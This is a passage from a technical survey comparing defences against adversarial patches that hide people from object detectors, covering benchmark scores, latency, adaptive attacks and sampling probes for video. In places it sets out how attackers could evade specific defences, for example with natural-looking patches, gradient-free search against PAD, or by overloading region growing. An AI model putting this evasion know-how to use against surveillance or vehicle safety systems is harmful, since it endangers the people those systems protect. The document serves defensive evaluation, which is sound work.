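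| UPPER | ordinary | no | 30.3 |
| CLS-DET | ordinary | no | 13.6 |
| P3 | natural-looking | no | 1.5 |
| P4 | natural-looking | no | 8.4 |

AntiStyler's gains depended more on a patch's appearance than on whether the patch had been used in tuning. The largest gains were on the T-SEA patches, which come from a method absent from the tuning images. The smallest was on P3, which comes from the same method as P1 and P2. P3 left much room for improvement, as it lowered the seven detectors' average from 82.6 on clean images to 39.9, but AntiStyler raised this only to 41.4 and made the result worse for two detectors.

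The averages are rough, partly because one detector, SSD, scored higher on repaired T-SEA images than on clean ones. But this roughness is too small to explain the gap between ordinary and natural-looking patches. AntiStyler works on many patches that its designers never used, as long as they look random, so an attacker who knows this has an obvious reason to choose a natural-looking patch.

### What the four defences take from known patches

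None of the four defences is strictly signature-independent, because each contains something that its designers learned from patches or chose using them.

AntiStyler trains on no patches, and its abstract calls the method "fully agnostic". But its random style is a signature, because Yankelev and colleagues chose it for its resemblance to the Gram matrices of adversarial regions. They also chose different settings for different image collections, so an operator with a new camera might need attacked images from that camera to find suitable settings.

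APEX relies on known attacks in more places. Its first step works because existing patches lie on or near the object they hide and still leave it with a low-scoring detection box. A stronger attack that drives the scores below 0.1 could exclude the hidden person from the search. Wang and colleagues also tried 625 combinations of settings and chose the one that found patches best, which they could measure only on images containing patches.

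PAD was run with the same settings throughout, and the two traits it looks for follow from a patch's origin more than from its colours or texture. The traits are therefore very broad, but they are still traits of patches. The compression trait does not depend on whether something is adversarial, since a harmless logo pasted into a photograph has it and a printed patch may not.

NutNet comes closest to the strict definition because it learns mostly from clean images. Its training also uses blocks of noise, which are a guess at what a patch might look like, but the guess need not be accurate, since changing the type of noise made little difference. Lin and colleagues also based the block size on known attacks, in which the smallest effective patches were about one thirtieth of the image's height.

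Unlike region growing, all four cover a region because of how it looks, without checking whether it affects the detector. They can therefore catch a patch whatever its goal, but they may also cover a harmless poster, and they would miss a patch that looks entirely ordinary.

### Where the seconds go

APEX took 6.94 to 9.21 seconds per image on one graphics card, depending on the detector and the images. Choosing the crops takes about 7 per cent of this time, locating the patch 63 per cent, and filling it in 30 per cent. Several cards can process more images at once. Without the filling step, which is not needed to raise an alarm, APEX still takes 3.6 to 6 seconds. Wang and colleagues measured PAD, which also builds heat maps and uses SAM, at 4.2 to 6.1 seconds per image, while Yankelev and colleagues measured it at about 55 seconds.

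A defence can avoid most of this work and still need no examples of patches. NutNet also builds a map of suspicious pixels, but it needs only one pass of a tiny network and two threshold comparisons. It gets its outlines from the errors themselves, so it doesn't need SAM. When Lin and colleagues added a network to fill in the masked areas, the AP on patched images rose by about four points, but the system processed fewer than half as many images per second. Filling in masked areas also slows signature-based defences.

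SAC can use a small segmenter because the segmenter has learned from examples what patches look like. PAD and APEX have no such examples, so they use SAM, a large model that can outline anything. This is part of the reason they are slow, but a defence can work without both patch examples and a large model, as NutNet and AntiStyler do.

NutNet and AntiStyler therefore show that a defence can be fast without examples of patches. They save time by judging appearance, however, so they do not show that a strictly signature-independent defence can be fast. PhySense avoids judging appearance and takes 37 milliseconds, but it checks the labels of objects that the detector has already found. Finding a hidden person by the patch's effect requires comparing the detector's output on at least two views of the scene. Two runs of the original YOLO take 44 milliseconds, but region growing takes 1.52 seconds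 because the two views to compare are not known in advance.

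## Eleven defences on the same images

The designers of a defence usually choose the patches, detectors and settings for their own tests, so scores are hard to compare across defences. Zheng and colleagues ran eleven defences on one set of attacked images. They took 1,000 photographs of people from INRIA and COCO, resized them to 416 × 416 pixels, and pasted a patch onto every person. Repeating this for 94 patches gave 94,000 images. Each attacker knew the detector but not the defence.

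The patches come from 13 attack methods and 11 detectors. Eight methods have one patch for each detector, 88 in all, and the other five have six in total. Three of the eight are versions of T-SEA that differ only in how they update the patch, and only two produce natural-looking patches. The main results seem to cover just these eight methods, since SAC's lowest score there is 20.62, above the 4.17 it got on AdvCloak.

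The table gives results for the nine defences without a mathematical guarantee. The lowest AP is the worst result across all combinations of attack and detector. Without an attack or a defence, the detectors averaged 92.70.

| What the defence relies on | Defence | Mean AP under attack | Lowest AP | AP on clean images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example patches | SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 | 44 ms |
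| Example patches | Ad-YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 | 62 ms |
| Example patches | NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 | under 0.5 s |
| A trait chosen by hand | LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 | under 1 s |
| A trait chosen by hand | Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 | 417 ms |
| A trait chosen by hand | Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 | over 0.3 s |
| Mismatch with the scene | PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 | about 30 s |
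| A model of ordinary images | DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 | over 1 s |
| A model of ordinary images | NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 | 71 ms |

Two of these defences are new to this report. Zmask looks for unusually strong activations inside the detector's network. DIFFender finds the patch and paints over it using a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step.

### Does more time buy more protection?

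In this benchmark, slower defences mostly do not protect better. NutNet has the highest mean AP and takes 71 milliseconds. PAD scores within half a point of NutNet but takes about 30 seconds, some 400 times as long, which Zheng and colleagues think limits its practical use. DIFFender takes more than a second and protects the detectors less well than SAC, the fastest of the nine.

Using less prior knowledge of patches also did not consistently help or hurt. NAPGuard, which was trained on example patches, scored within a point of NutNet and PAD, while DIFFender and Zmask were about 20 points behind. NAPGuard had the best mean AP on five of the eleven detectors, NutNet on four and PAD on two.

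The differences are clearer in the worst cases, which matter more because an attacker can choose the attack. NutNet's lowest score was 55.79, compared with 20.62 for SAC and 26.59 for Ad-YOLO. Zheng and colleagues also compared the nine on AdvCloak and four other attacks with patches of various shapes, and all nine did worst on AdvCloak. NutNet scored 64.14 on it and PAD 59.04, ahead of NAPGuard at 52.21 and every defence built on a hand-picked trait. These results give some support to the idea that defences without patch examples cover more attacks, but none to the idea that they must be slow.

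NutNet is fast, but it lowered AP on clean images by 3.3 points on average, and from 95.58 to 87.20 with YOLOv7. It didn't help YOLOv7 under attack either, where mean AP was 63.66 with NutNet and 65.14 with no defence. NAPGuard barely lowered AP on clean images, so an operator whose cameras rarely capture a patch might reasonably prefer it, despite its weaker worst case.

The remaining two defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are certified, meaning their designers prove a guarantee against every patch within set limits on size and number. ObjectSeeker runs the detector on many parts of the image and is the defence in the benchmark most similar to region growing. Zheng and colleagues tested both separately, using T-SEA patches. With YOLOv3 and one patch, ObjectSeeker reached an AP of 69.16, compared with 87.42 for NutNet and 32.20 without a defence. With two patches, ObjectSeeker's AP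 fell by only a quarter of a point, while NutNet's fell by more than three. However, ObjectSeeker exhaustively tries possible patch locations, so its computing time grows exponentially with the number of patches.

AP on one known attack shows how much a guarantee reduces ordinary performance, but it understates the guarantee's value, because the guarantee also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. A conflict between speed and coverage may therefore remain for defences that check a patch's effect on the detector, even though NutNet avoids it by checking appearance.

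### Finding the patch and rescuing the detection

NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other defence, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating patches. Zheng and colleagues conclude that designers should judge a defence by the AP for the attacked object rather than by how well it finds the patch.

They measured location by the overlap between the defence's mask and the true patch, in two ways:

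$$\text{SmIoU} = \frac{\sum_n TP_n}{\sum_n (TP_n + FP_n + FN_n)} \qquad \text{NmIoU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{TP_n}{TP_n + FP_n + FN_n}$$

In image $n$, $TP_n$ is the number of patch pixels that the mask covers, $FN_n$ the number it misses, and $FP_n$ the number of other pixels it covers. $N$ is the number of images. SmIoU pools the pixels of all images, so large patches dominate it, while NmIoU gives each image equal weight. Suppose a defence masks 9,000 pixels of a 10,000-pixel patch in one image and misses a 400-pixel patch entirely in another. SmIoU is then 9,000 / 10,400, or 0.87, but NmIoU is 0.45.

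Both scores treat a missed patch pixel and a wrongly covered background pixel as equally bad, but the two errors affect the detector very differently. A mask that covers a whole 10,000-pixel patch and 40,000 pixels of wall has an overlap of 0.2, and so does a mask that covers 2,000 pixels of the patch and nothing else. The detector can probably find the person in the first case, but in the second, four fifths of the patch is still uncovered.

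On the patches of Thys and colleagues, SAC and NutNet had almost the same pooled overlap, 20.9 and 20.8 per cent, but the AP was 52.37 with SAC and 72.32 with NutNet. NAPGuard's overlap was about three times as high, at 65.2 per cent, but its AP was only two points above NutNet's. SAC tends to draw small masks that stay within the patch. PAD often covers large areas of background as well as the patch, which reduces its overlap score more than its protection.

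The defences found larger patches more easily but restored fewer detections, presumably because a large patch covers more of the person. The fill used to cover the patch mattered less. Black worked somewhat better than grey, the reverse of what Liang and colleagues found for their Grad-CAM filter, and filling in plausible content gave mixed results.

### Natural-looking patches evade more and hide less

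The benchmark contains two kinds of natural-looking patch, both pictures of dogs. GNAP makes them with a generative adversarial network and DM-NAP with a diffusion model. The table shows the AP for detecting people under these patches and two ordinary attacks, first with no defence and then with each of four defences.

| Attack | Appearance | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
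| T-SEA | ordinary | 36.57 | 48.79 | 79.21 | 73.55 | 68.03 |
| Thys and colleagues | ordinary | 33.89 | 52.37 | 74.36 | 68.36 | 72.32 |
| GNAP | natural-looking | 73.48 | 73.47 | 81.26 | 83.15 | 80.50 |
| DM-NAP | natural-looking | 71.23 | 71.42 | 74.01 | 84.59 | 81.32 |

SAC was useless against the natural-looking patches. Its masks had a pooled overlap of 0.07 per cent with the GNAP patches, so it almost never found them. NAPGuard, which was built for such patches, gained 7.8 points on GNAP but only 2.8 on DM-NAP. PAD gained 13.4 points on DM-NAP and NutNet gained 10.1, so defences that had not learned from example patches had an advantage there.

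The gains are small partly because these attacks do less damage in the first place. A patch that leaves the AP above 70 leaves little to restore. An attacker cares about the final AP, and for SAC, PAD and NutNet it was lower with both ordinary patches than with either natural-looking one. With NAPGuard, DM-NAP did about as much damage as the patches of Thys and colleagues. On these figures, someone trying to get past SAC or NutNet would still do better with a garish T-SEA patch than with a picture of a dog, unless a guard is also watching and might notice the patch.

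PAD and NutNet also cover appearing attacks. Zheng and colleagues pasted a patch that YOLOv2 detects as a person into images without people. PAD and NutNet removed every false detection on all six detectors tested, while Ad-YOLO made the attack more effective on five of them. The test was narrow, however, because it used only one such patch.

### Printed patches in front of a camera

For their physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and took 540 frames with a phone at three, six and nine metres, from different angles and in five levels of light. The attacks weakened with distance, and the defences worked better in brighter light. The defences did worst when the patch faced the camera to within about 30 degrees, as it normally would on a person walking towards an entrance camera. AP at those angles was 30 to 50 per cent lower than at other angles.

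Most defences that did well on pasted patches also did well on printed ones. PAD was the exception, and several defences that had trailed it on pasted patches beat it on printed ones. It still removed the printed patches, but it often mistook people for patches and painted over them too. Wang and colleagues independently found the same fault in their test, where PAD also covered parts of people's bodies. PAD's high mean AP in the main table therefore probably overstates how useful it would be with a real camera.

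SAC did even worse in that second test, where the attack success rate with SAC was identical to the rate without a defence for all five detectors at both distances. LGS lowered the average success rate by only about a third. Jedi, which is among the weakest defences in the benchmark's main table, came close to APEX. Wang and colleagues used only one kind of printed patch, but the contrast suggests that results on pasted patches alone are not enough to choose a defence.

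### Attacks adapted to each defence

Zheng and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence. The attacks took different forms:

- For SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, they repeated the adaptive attacks from the original papers.
- For Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, they added the defence's own output to the patch loss, so that training would produce a patch the defence overlooks.
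- For LGS, which looks for abrupt changes between pixels, they rewarded smoothness.
- For PAD, they could not trace gradients through SAM, the large model that outlines regions. They instead constrained the patch to stay consistent with its surroundings.

PAD was the most robust of the defences that detect or outline patches, while the attackers bypassed SAC easily. LGS also failed, because a patch can work without abrupt pixel changes. Zmask and Jedi were fairly robust. Zheng and colleagues argue that these two target a property a patch can hardly work without, either strong activation inside the network or high entropy in the image, so suppressing it weakens the attack. DIFFender was more robust than NutNet, which they attribute to the randomness of DIFFender's diffusion model.

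The explanation for Zmask and Jedi is plausible, and a good defence should create the conflict it describes between the attacker's aims. But both defences protect the detectors poorly even against ordinary attacks. An attacker gains little by adapting to Zmask, because a patch that wasn't designed to evade it can already reduce the AP to 6.43.

Reusing the original papers' attacks is also a lenient test. The five defences' designers had already examined these attacks, and designers rarely publish a defence with an attack that defeats it. Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard faced new attacks, so comparing them with those five defences is not quite fair.

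### Is PAD robust, or only hard to optimise against?

The result for PAD, the method of Jing and colleagues, depends heavily on what the attacker could compute. Ordinary patch training relies on gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel affects the outcome. PAD counts grey values, rounds numbers when it recompresses the image, and applies thresholds to the heat map and to SAM's outlines. A small change to a pixel usually doesn't alter the output of these steps, so the gradient is zero or undefined even when a larger change would defeat the defence.

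Obfuscated gradients "give a false sense of security", according to the title of a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that Zheng and colleagues cite. A defence that obfuscates gradients may have a weakness that gradient-based optimisation cannot find.

The substitute attack on PAD may also have given the patch the wrong property. It made the patch resemble its surroundings, on the assumption that PAD flags whatever does not match them. But PAD's published equations keep areas of high mutual information, which tend to be busy textures. If the code follows the equations, an attacker should aim for a patch with little texture, whether or not it matches the scene.

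As with NutNet, an attacker could also try smooth approximations or a genetic search. The attacker may not even need gradients through SAM, because PAD won't select an outline over a patch if the heat map has low values there. PAD also tends to paint over people, so an attacker could try to use PAD itself to hide a person. SAM can outline a whole person as one region, and PAD blacks out a region if the heat map covers enough of it. A pattern that produces high heat-map values over most of a person's clothing might be enough.

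PAD's slowness makes it look more robust in comparisons where every defence is attacked for the same amount of computing time. Testing 10,000 candidate patches on one image each takes about three and a half days with PAD, at 30 seconds per run, but 12 minutes with NutNet, at 71 milliseconds. An attacker with eight graphics cards could finish the PAD search in under half a day, so the slowness inconveniences attackers but doesn't stop them.

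Some of PAD's robustness could still be real. A patch that has to blend into its surroundings has less freedom to disturb the detector, and the natural-looking patches in the benchmark were weaker. But the experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of the missing gradients. Running the same gradient-free search against PAD and NutNet, with an equal number of attempts, would be a much better test. Until someone does that, PAD's advantage over NutNet under adaptive attack is weak evidence for choosing the slower defence.

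DIFFender's randomness calls for similar caution, because an attacker can run a random defence many times and average the results. This takes longer but restores a usable direction for improving the patch.

### Why timings from different papers do not fit one scale

PAD took about 30 seconds per image in the benchmark, 4.2 to 6.1 seconds on a single A6000 graphics card in tests by Wang and colleagues, and about 55 seconds according to the AntiStyler paper. Hardware speed alone does not seem to explain these differences, because it should change the other defences' times by a similar factor. SAC was instead slower in the tests by Wang and colleagues, at 90 to 280 milliseconds compared with 44 in the benchmark. PAD therefore took nearly 700 times as long as SAC in the benchmark but only 21 to 47 times as long in the other tests.

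Even the speed ranking differs between studies. SAC was the fastest of the nine defences in the benchmark, but Wang and colleagues measured LGS at 0.03 to 0.11 seconds, faster than SAC with every combination of detector and dataset they tried.

The images, detector and code can all affect such a figure, as well as the graphics card. With the same Faster R-CNN detector, SAC took twice as long on infrared pictures as on COCO photographs. The choice of detector matters most for defences that run it repeatedly. On COCO, ObjectSeeker needed 4.07 seconds with YOLOv4 and 1.67 with YOLOv8, while PAD's time changed much less. Wang and colleagues compute APEX's mutual information in large batches, and a program that handled one pair of windows at a time could produce the same map far more slowly.

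Papers also differ in what they count as a defence's running time. NutNet's designers reported that it adds about 8 per cent to the detector's running time. The benchmark's figure of 71 milliseconds probably includes the detector's own run, because if it were all added time, the detector alone would need almost 0.9 seconds.

A figure in seconds per image can measure throughput. Wang and colleagues report that using eight graphics cards reduces APEX's time from 7.39 to 1.21 seconds per image. Each card processes different images, so each image still takes about seven seconds.

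The benchmark does not include either of the two methods by Liang and colleagues, and adding them to its table would be a mistake. Region growing, at 1.52 seconds, is between 3 and 36 times as fast as PAD, depending on which measurement of PAD is used. Only a test of both on the same machine, with the same images and detector, could determine the ratio.

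## Running the slow check alongside the detector

Liang and colleagues suggest running their slow signature-independent check in parallel, which could mean three things. A system can split the check of one image across several processors, which shortens latency. It can check several images at the same time, which raises throughput but leaves latency unchanged. Or it can let the detector's output take effect while the check is still running. The check then adds no delay, but its result comes after the system has acted on the image.

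### Splitting the check of one image

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) describes a check that is easy to split. ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it makes two copies of the image, one with each side masked, which gives 120 copies. When a line doesn't cross the patch, one of its two copies hides the whole patch and may still show enough of the person to detect. ObjectSeeker runs an ordinary detector on every copy and adds objects that the detector missed in the full image.

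The copies can be checked independently, so eight graphics cards can share the work. Xiang and colleagues report that this makes the check 6.6 times as fast. Together with other programming improvements, it cuts the latency to 40 milliseconds, compared with the 3.6 to 4 seconds that Feng and colleagues measured on one card. Without the additional cards, the latency would be about 264 milliseconds, so they account for less than half of the improvement.

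Eight cards do not give an eightfold speed-up if part of the work cannot be split. If that part is a share $s$ of the total, the speed-up with $N$ cards is

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

A speed-up of 6.6 with eight cards means that $s$ is about 3 per cent. If that share stayed the same, no number of cards could make the check more than about 33 times as fast.

Region growing seems much harder to split, because each step needs the detector's result on the previous region. Liang and colleagues propose growing several candidate regions at once on several detectors, but they give no timings. Judging by their published algorithm, the gain could be large. The program calculates a class probability and an entropy for every block before the region starts to grow, and these values stay fixed. The detector's result only determines which of the two guides the next step, and that changes just once, when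 the detector first finds the person.

A program could therefore work out all the regions on the class-probability path in advance and run the detector on them in parallel. It could then work out the entropy path from the first region with a person in it and check those regions in parallel as well. Including the initial pass over the image, this takes three detector runs in sequence, or about 66 milliseconds with the original YOLO, not counting the time to compute entropy. The 1.52 seconds is therefore not a fixed limit on the method's latency. However, the parallel version would need up to 36 detectors, and many of their runs would be wasted, because the sequential version stops as soon as the person vanishes.

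### DetectorGuard: a second model beside the detector

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) avoids running the detector repeatedly. It runs an ordinary detector and a second model on the same image. The second model maps where objects seem to be, without naming them. If the map shows an object where the detector has drawn no box, DetectorGuard raises an alarm. If the detector draws a box where the map shows no object, DetectorGuard accepts the box, because the second model often misses objects.

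The second model has to keep working when there is a patch in the image. It uses BagNet, a network in which each feature depends on an area of only 33 × 33 pixels. In a common network such as ResNet-50, the corresponding area is 483 × 483 pixels, so even a small patch can affect most of the features. For a patch $p$ pixels wide, features that each cover $r$ pixels, and a spacing of $s$ pixels between features, the number of affected features along each axis is at most

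$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

With a patch 32 pixels wide and a spacing of 8 pixels, this gives (32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8 features along each side, so the patch can affect at most 64 of the map's 2,304 features, or 2.8 per cent.

DetectorGuard also limits how much each affected feature can change the result. It replaces negative evidence for an object with zero before adding up the evidence in a small window. If four features contribute 3, 5, 4 and −2, the total is 12 because the −2 counts as 0. A patch that controls the 5 and the 4 can reduce both to zero, but the 3 remains. Without this rule, the attacker could change either value to −100 and cancel all the other evidence.

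These limits make a mathematical guarantee possible. For a given object in a clean image, Xiang and Mittal set all the evidence that a patch could affect to zero and check whether a large enough cluster remains on the map. They repeat this for every allowed patch position. If a cluster always remains, no patch of that size can hide the object without raising an alarm, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. The detector will either find at least part of the object or leave the cluster unexplained, which triggers the alarm.

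The guarantee covers hiding attacks with a single patch of 32 × 32 pixels, and only for objects that pass this test. With YOLOv4 as the detector, 24.6 per cent of the objects in Pascal VOC pass when the patch is far from the object, but only 7.5 per cent pass when the patch can be anywhere on it. In KITTI, a collection of driving images, the shares are 30.6 and 2.1 per cent. The lower figures apply to people wearing or holding a patch. They are low partly because many objects are tiny, with almost 45 per cent of those in KITTI having a smaller area than the patch. DetectorGuard may also catch attacks on objects that fail the test, but without a guarantee.

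The cost in time is small. On Pascal VOC images, YOLOv4 takes 54.0 milliseconds, the second model 48.5, and the comparison 0.2. On one graphics card the total is 102.7 milliseconds. On two cards, both models can run at once, and the total is

$$t = \max(t_{detector},\, t_{second}) + t_{comparison} = 54.2 \text{ ms}$$

Xiang and Mittal calculated this figure from the separate times instead of measuring it on two cards. DetectorGuard checks for hidden objects without needing examples of patches, so a signature-independent check for hiding attacks can be fast. DetectorGuard gets this speed from a second model that is much weaker than the detector.

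False alarms are a bigger obstacle. With YOLOv4, DetectorGuard flagged 4.0 per cent of clean Pascal VOC images and 1.7 per cent of clean KITTI images. At the 17.8 frames per second calculated for KITTI with two cards, a rate of 1.7 per cent would mean a false alarm about every three seconds on average, though in video the alarms would probably cluster. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a vehicle could return control to the driver after an alarm, which would be impractical if alarms came that often.

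ObjectSeeker raises no alarms because it adds the missing boxes. Xiang and colleagues compared the two defences on Pascal VOC, using the detector YOLOR and a patch covering 1 per cent of the image. With the patch on the object, ObjectSeeker guaranteed detection of 21.5 per cent of objects, while DetectorGuard guaranteed detection or an alarm for 12.0 per cent. DetectorGuard took about twice as long as the detector alone. ObjectSeeker needed more than 20 times as long as the detector alone before its guarantee covered more objects than DetectorGuard's.

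### PatchBlock: cleaning images on the CPU

A computer's main processor (CPU) often has spare capacity while the graphics card (GPU) runs the detector. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, use it to clean each image before the detector receives it. While the GPU processes one image, the CPU can prepare the next. Their defence, PatchBlock, works in three stages:

1. Chunking cuts the image into windows, using a window size of 50 pixels.
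2. Separating measures the mutual information between each window and its neighbours and picks out the most unusual windows.
3. Mitigating simplifies those windows so that the patch loses its effect.

The second stage uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly cuts a set of values in two until each value is alone. Unusual values take fewer cuts to isolate. Among 5, 6, 7, 8 and 40, a single cut at 20 isolates the 40, but isolating the 6 takes at least two. An ordinary isolation forest cuts at random, but PatchBlock chooses cuts that separate the values clearly, so it needs fewer. The third stage uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a window down into simple patterns in order of importance. PatchBlock keeps enough patterns to preserve 85 to 90 per cent of the window's information and discards the rest.

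Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that patches have unusually high mutual information with their surroundings. This supports the suspicion that the maps in PAD and APEX pick out busy texture, even though both papers describe patches as having low mutual information. High mutual information is a signature, so PatchBlock is signature-based, although it doesn't train on patches.

On a laptop with an RTX 3080 Ti graphics card, a patch reduced the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-50 from 79.45 to 3.0 per cent, and PatchBlock restored it to 68.65 per cent. For a vision transformer, accuracy fell from 83.85 to 0 per cent and recovered to 77.90 per cent. The patch of Thys and colleagues reduced YOLOv4's accuracy on INRIA from 100 to 14.28 per cent, and the AP with PatchBlock was 92.86 per cent. That test may have been very small, since 2 out of 14 and 13 out of 14 give the same percentages.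 None of the attacks was adapted to PatchBlock. PatchBlock also alters a fixed share of the windows in every image, and there are no separate scores for clean images altered in this way.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that cleaning images on the CPU preserves throughput, but they report processing times instead of measured images per second. When two stages run in a pipeline, the slower one limits throughput. The table shows the throughput their times imply if the CPU cleans one image at a time. The classifier is VGG-19, and the Jetson devices are small computers for robots and vehicles.

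| Device | PatchBlock, classification | Classifier | Implied pace, classification | PatchBlock, person detection | Implied limit, person detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 72 ms | 13 ms | 14 images/s | 326 ms | 3.1 images/s |
| Jetson Orin | 205 ms | 53 ms | 4.9 images/s | 782 ms | 1.3 images/s |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 317 ms | 113 ms | 3.2 images/s | 1,384 ms | 0.7 images/s |

On the laptop, the classifier alone could process 77 images per second, so PatchBlock would slow it to less than a fifth of that. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore process two to four images at a time on the CPU. This preserves the classifier's throughput only if the CPU can clean the batch in little more time than it takes to clean one image. The program already spreads the mutual-information calculation for one image over several processor cores, so the CPU may have little capacity left for the other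 images.

Batches also increase latency. With a camera at 30 frames per second, the first image in a batch of four waits 100 milliseconds for the other three to arrive. Even without batches, the detector cannot start on an image until PatchBlock has cleaned it. On the Orin Nano, this delays the detector's output for each image by at least 1.4 seconds. In DetectorGuard, the detector receives the original image, so its box is ready whether or not the second model has finished.

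### Forty-six workers for one camera

Wang and colleagues ran APEX with each processor checking a different image. They used up to eight A6000 graphics cards, with YOLOv3 as the detector and images from INRIA.

| Graphics cards | Average time per image | Images per second | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.39 s | 0.14 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.09 s | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.58 s | 0.39 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 1.21 s | 0.83 | 6.1 |

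Adding cards improves only throughput, since each image still takes about 7.4 seconds to check. At the efficiency measured with eight cards, checking every frame from a 30-frame-per-second camera would require about 290 cards.

Suppose a worker is a processor or group of processors that handles one image at a time. If a check takes $t$ seconds per image and a camera produces $f$ frames per second, checking every frame requires at least $f \times t$ workers. Region growing takes 1.52 seconds per image, so at 30 frames per second it requires 30 × 1.52 = 45.6, rounded up to 46 workers. A result then arrives every 33 milliseconds, but each one is still 1.52 seconds late, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 21 metres in that time.

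With too few workers, the delay keeps growing. A single worker could check only 39 of the 1,800 frames that arrive in a minute. If it checked them in order, it would finish the last frame about 45 minutes after that frame arrived. The operator would have to skip frames or add workers.

Forty-six workers would be busy 99 per cent of the time, so a few difficult images in a row would cause a queue. Region growing takes longer when there are more people to follow, and an attacker could exploit this by bringing companions or holding up pictures of people. To address a similar attack, in which false detections overload an object tracker, *TrackShield* (2026) caps how many candidates the tracker compares at each stage. A cap on region growing would limit the delay but leave parts of the image unchecked.

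### What a system can do with a late verdict

For recorded surveillance, the delay hardly matters. Investigators checking ten minutes of footage for a patch would have 18,000 frames to process, which would take region growing 7.6 hours on one worker or about ten minutes on 46. They could still use a late result to correct the record, for example by adding a hidden person to a list of everyone who entered a building. Even PAD, at 30 seconds per image, would be usable for a short recording.

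Access control can often wait for the slow check to finish before doing anything that is hard to undo. For example, an entrance may have two doors and a camera that counts the people between them, to stop anyone from slipping in behind an authorised visitor. A hidden second person would make the count too low. If the inner door stays locked until the check has finished, the visitor waits 1.52 seconds with region growing and about seven seconds with APEX. Each visit requires checking only a few frames, so one or two workers may be enough. If the door instead opens as soon as the detector reports one person, the second person can be about two metres further on when the alarm sounds.

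Driving allows much less time. According to *TrackShield*, an autonomous vehicle's camera system commonly has 33 to 100 milliseconds per frame. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) cites a 100-millisecond limit for safety-critical applications from the SAE J2735 standard. A 1.52-second verdict takes 15 to 46 times as long as these limits allow. DetectorGuard would meet the 100-millisecond limit on two cards, and ObjectSeeker would meet it on eight.

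The effect of the delay depends on the vehicle's speed. In a test for *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a car drove towards a person with a printed patch on their chest. The detector, YOLOv4-tiny, missed the person for the last four metres before the collision. These took more than two seconds, so the car averaged less than two metres per second. If region growing had detected the patch in the first of those frames, the car would have had about one metre left when the alarm came, and could have stopped in about 30 centimetres. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car would have covered the four metres in 0.3 seconds, long before region growing finished.

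An attack can also end before the check finishes. *RACF* (2026) describes a vehicle that sends its sensor data to a nearby server, which runs the check and returns braking decisions. To test it, the researchers placed an adversarial patch over a stop sign in the camera image for a random period between 0.5 and 3 seconds while the car should have been braking. If the check took 1.52 seconds, the patch would disappear before the first result in about 41 per cent of such trials.

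A late result from the slow check can still be useful if the vehicle keeps track of where objects were. *AdROD* (2026) uses a Kalman filter, which estimates each object's position, size and motion from earlier detections and predicts where it will be next. If a person disappears from the detector's output, the vehicle can treat the predicted position as occupied until the check finishes. This works only if the detector found the person before the patch took effect, and the prediction becomes less reliable over time. A pedestrian who changes direction can be two metres away from the predicted position after 1.52 seconds.

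The vehicle can also drive slowly enough to wait for the verdict. At speed $v$, with a delay $t$ and a braking deceleration $a$, it needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. Suppose the vehicle must be able to stop within 20 metres and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, it can travel at 58 kilometres per hour, but with a delay of 1.52 seconds, it can only travel at 33. A delivery robot moving at 5 kilometres per hour needs just 2.3 metres to stop, even with the longer delay.

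## Checking only a sample of frames

Region growing needs 46 workers to check every frame from a camera at 30 frames per second, but a single worker can check about one frame in 46. Liang and colleagues suggest using their slow method this way, as "a probe to catch the unknown attacks via sampling". A fast defence would handle known patches, while the probe would look for patches that the fast defence misses. Liang and colleagues did not test this idea, and their results come from single images, so the figures for a probe on video have to be calculated.

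### How likely a probe is to catch a patch

Suppose a program checks each frame with probability $1/k$, and a check on a frame with a working patch succeeds with probability $d$. The chance of catching the patch on any one frame is then $d/k$. If the outcomes on different frames are independent, the chance of catching it at least once in $T$ frames is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{d}{k}\right)^T$$

Region growing caught 95 of 100 patched images, so $d$ is about 0.95. With one worker per camera, $k$ is 46. The probe then has a 46.5 per cent chance of catching a patch that is in view for one second. The chance rises to 90 per cent after 3.7 seconds and 99.8 per cent after ten seconds, or 300 frames.

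$T$ counts only the frames in which the patch works. When the patch fails, the detector finds the person in the full frame, so region growing detects no disappearance.

One worker could also serve ten cameras, which makes $k$ 460. The chance of catching a patch during ten seconds in view then falls to 46 per cent. That is poor protection against a single intruder, but it may be enough to find a patch that people use repeatedly. After five such appearances, the chance that the probe has caught the patch at least once is about 95 per cent.

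### When more frames do not help

The formula assumes that a check which fails on one frame may well succeed on the next. Two very different situations would both produce the 95 per cent that Liang and colleagues measured. In one, region growing misses every patch on 5 per cent of frames. In the other, it catches 95 per cent of patches on every frame and never catches the rest. Their test apparently used one image per patch, so it cannot distinguish between the two. In the second situation, the chance of catching a randomly chosen patch is

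$$P = d\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^T\right]$$

This can never exceed $d$, however long the patch stays in view.

| Time in view | Frames | Independent outcomes | Same outcome on every frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 15 | 26.9% | 26.7% |
| 1 s | 30 | 46.5% | 45.9% |
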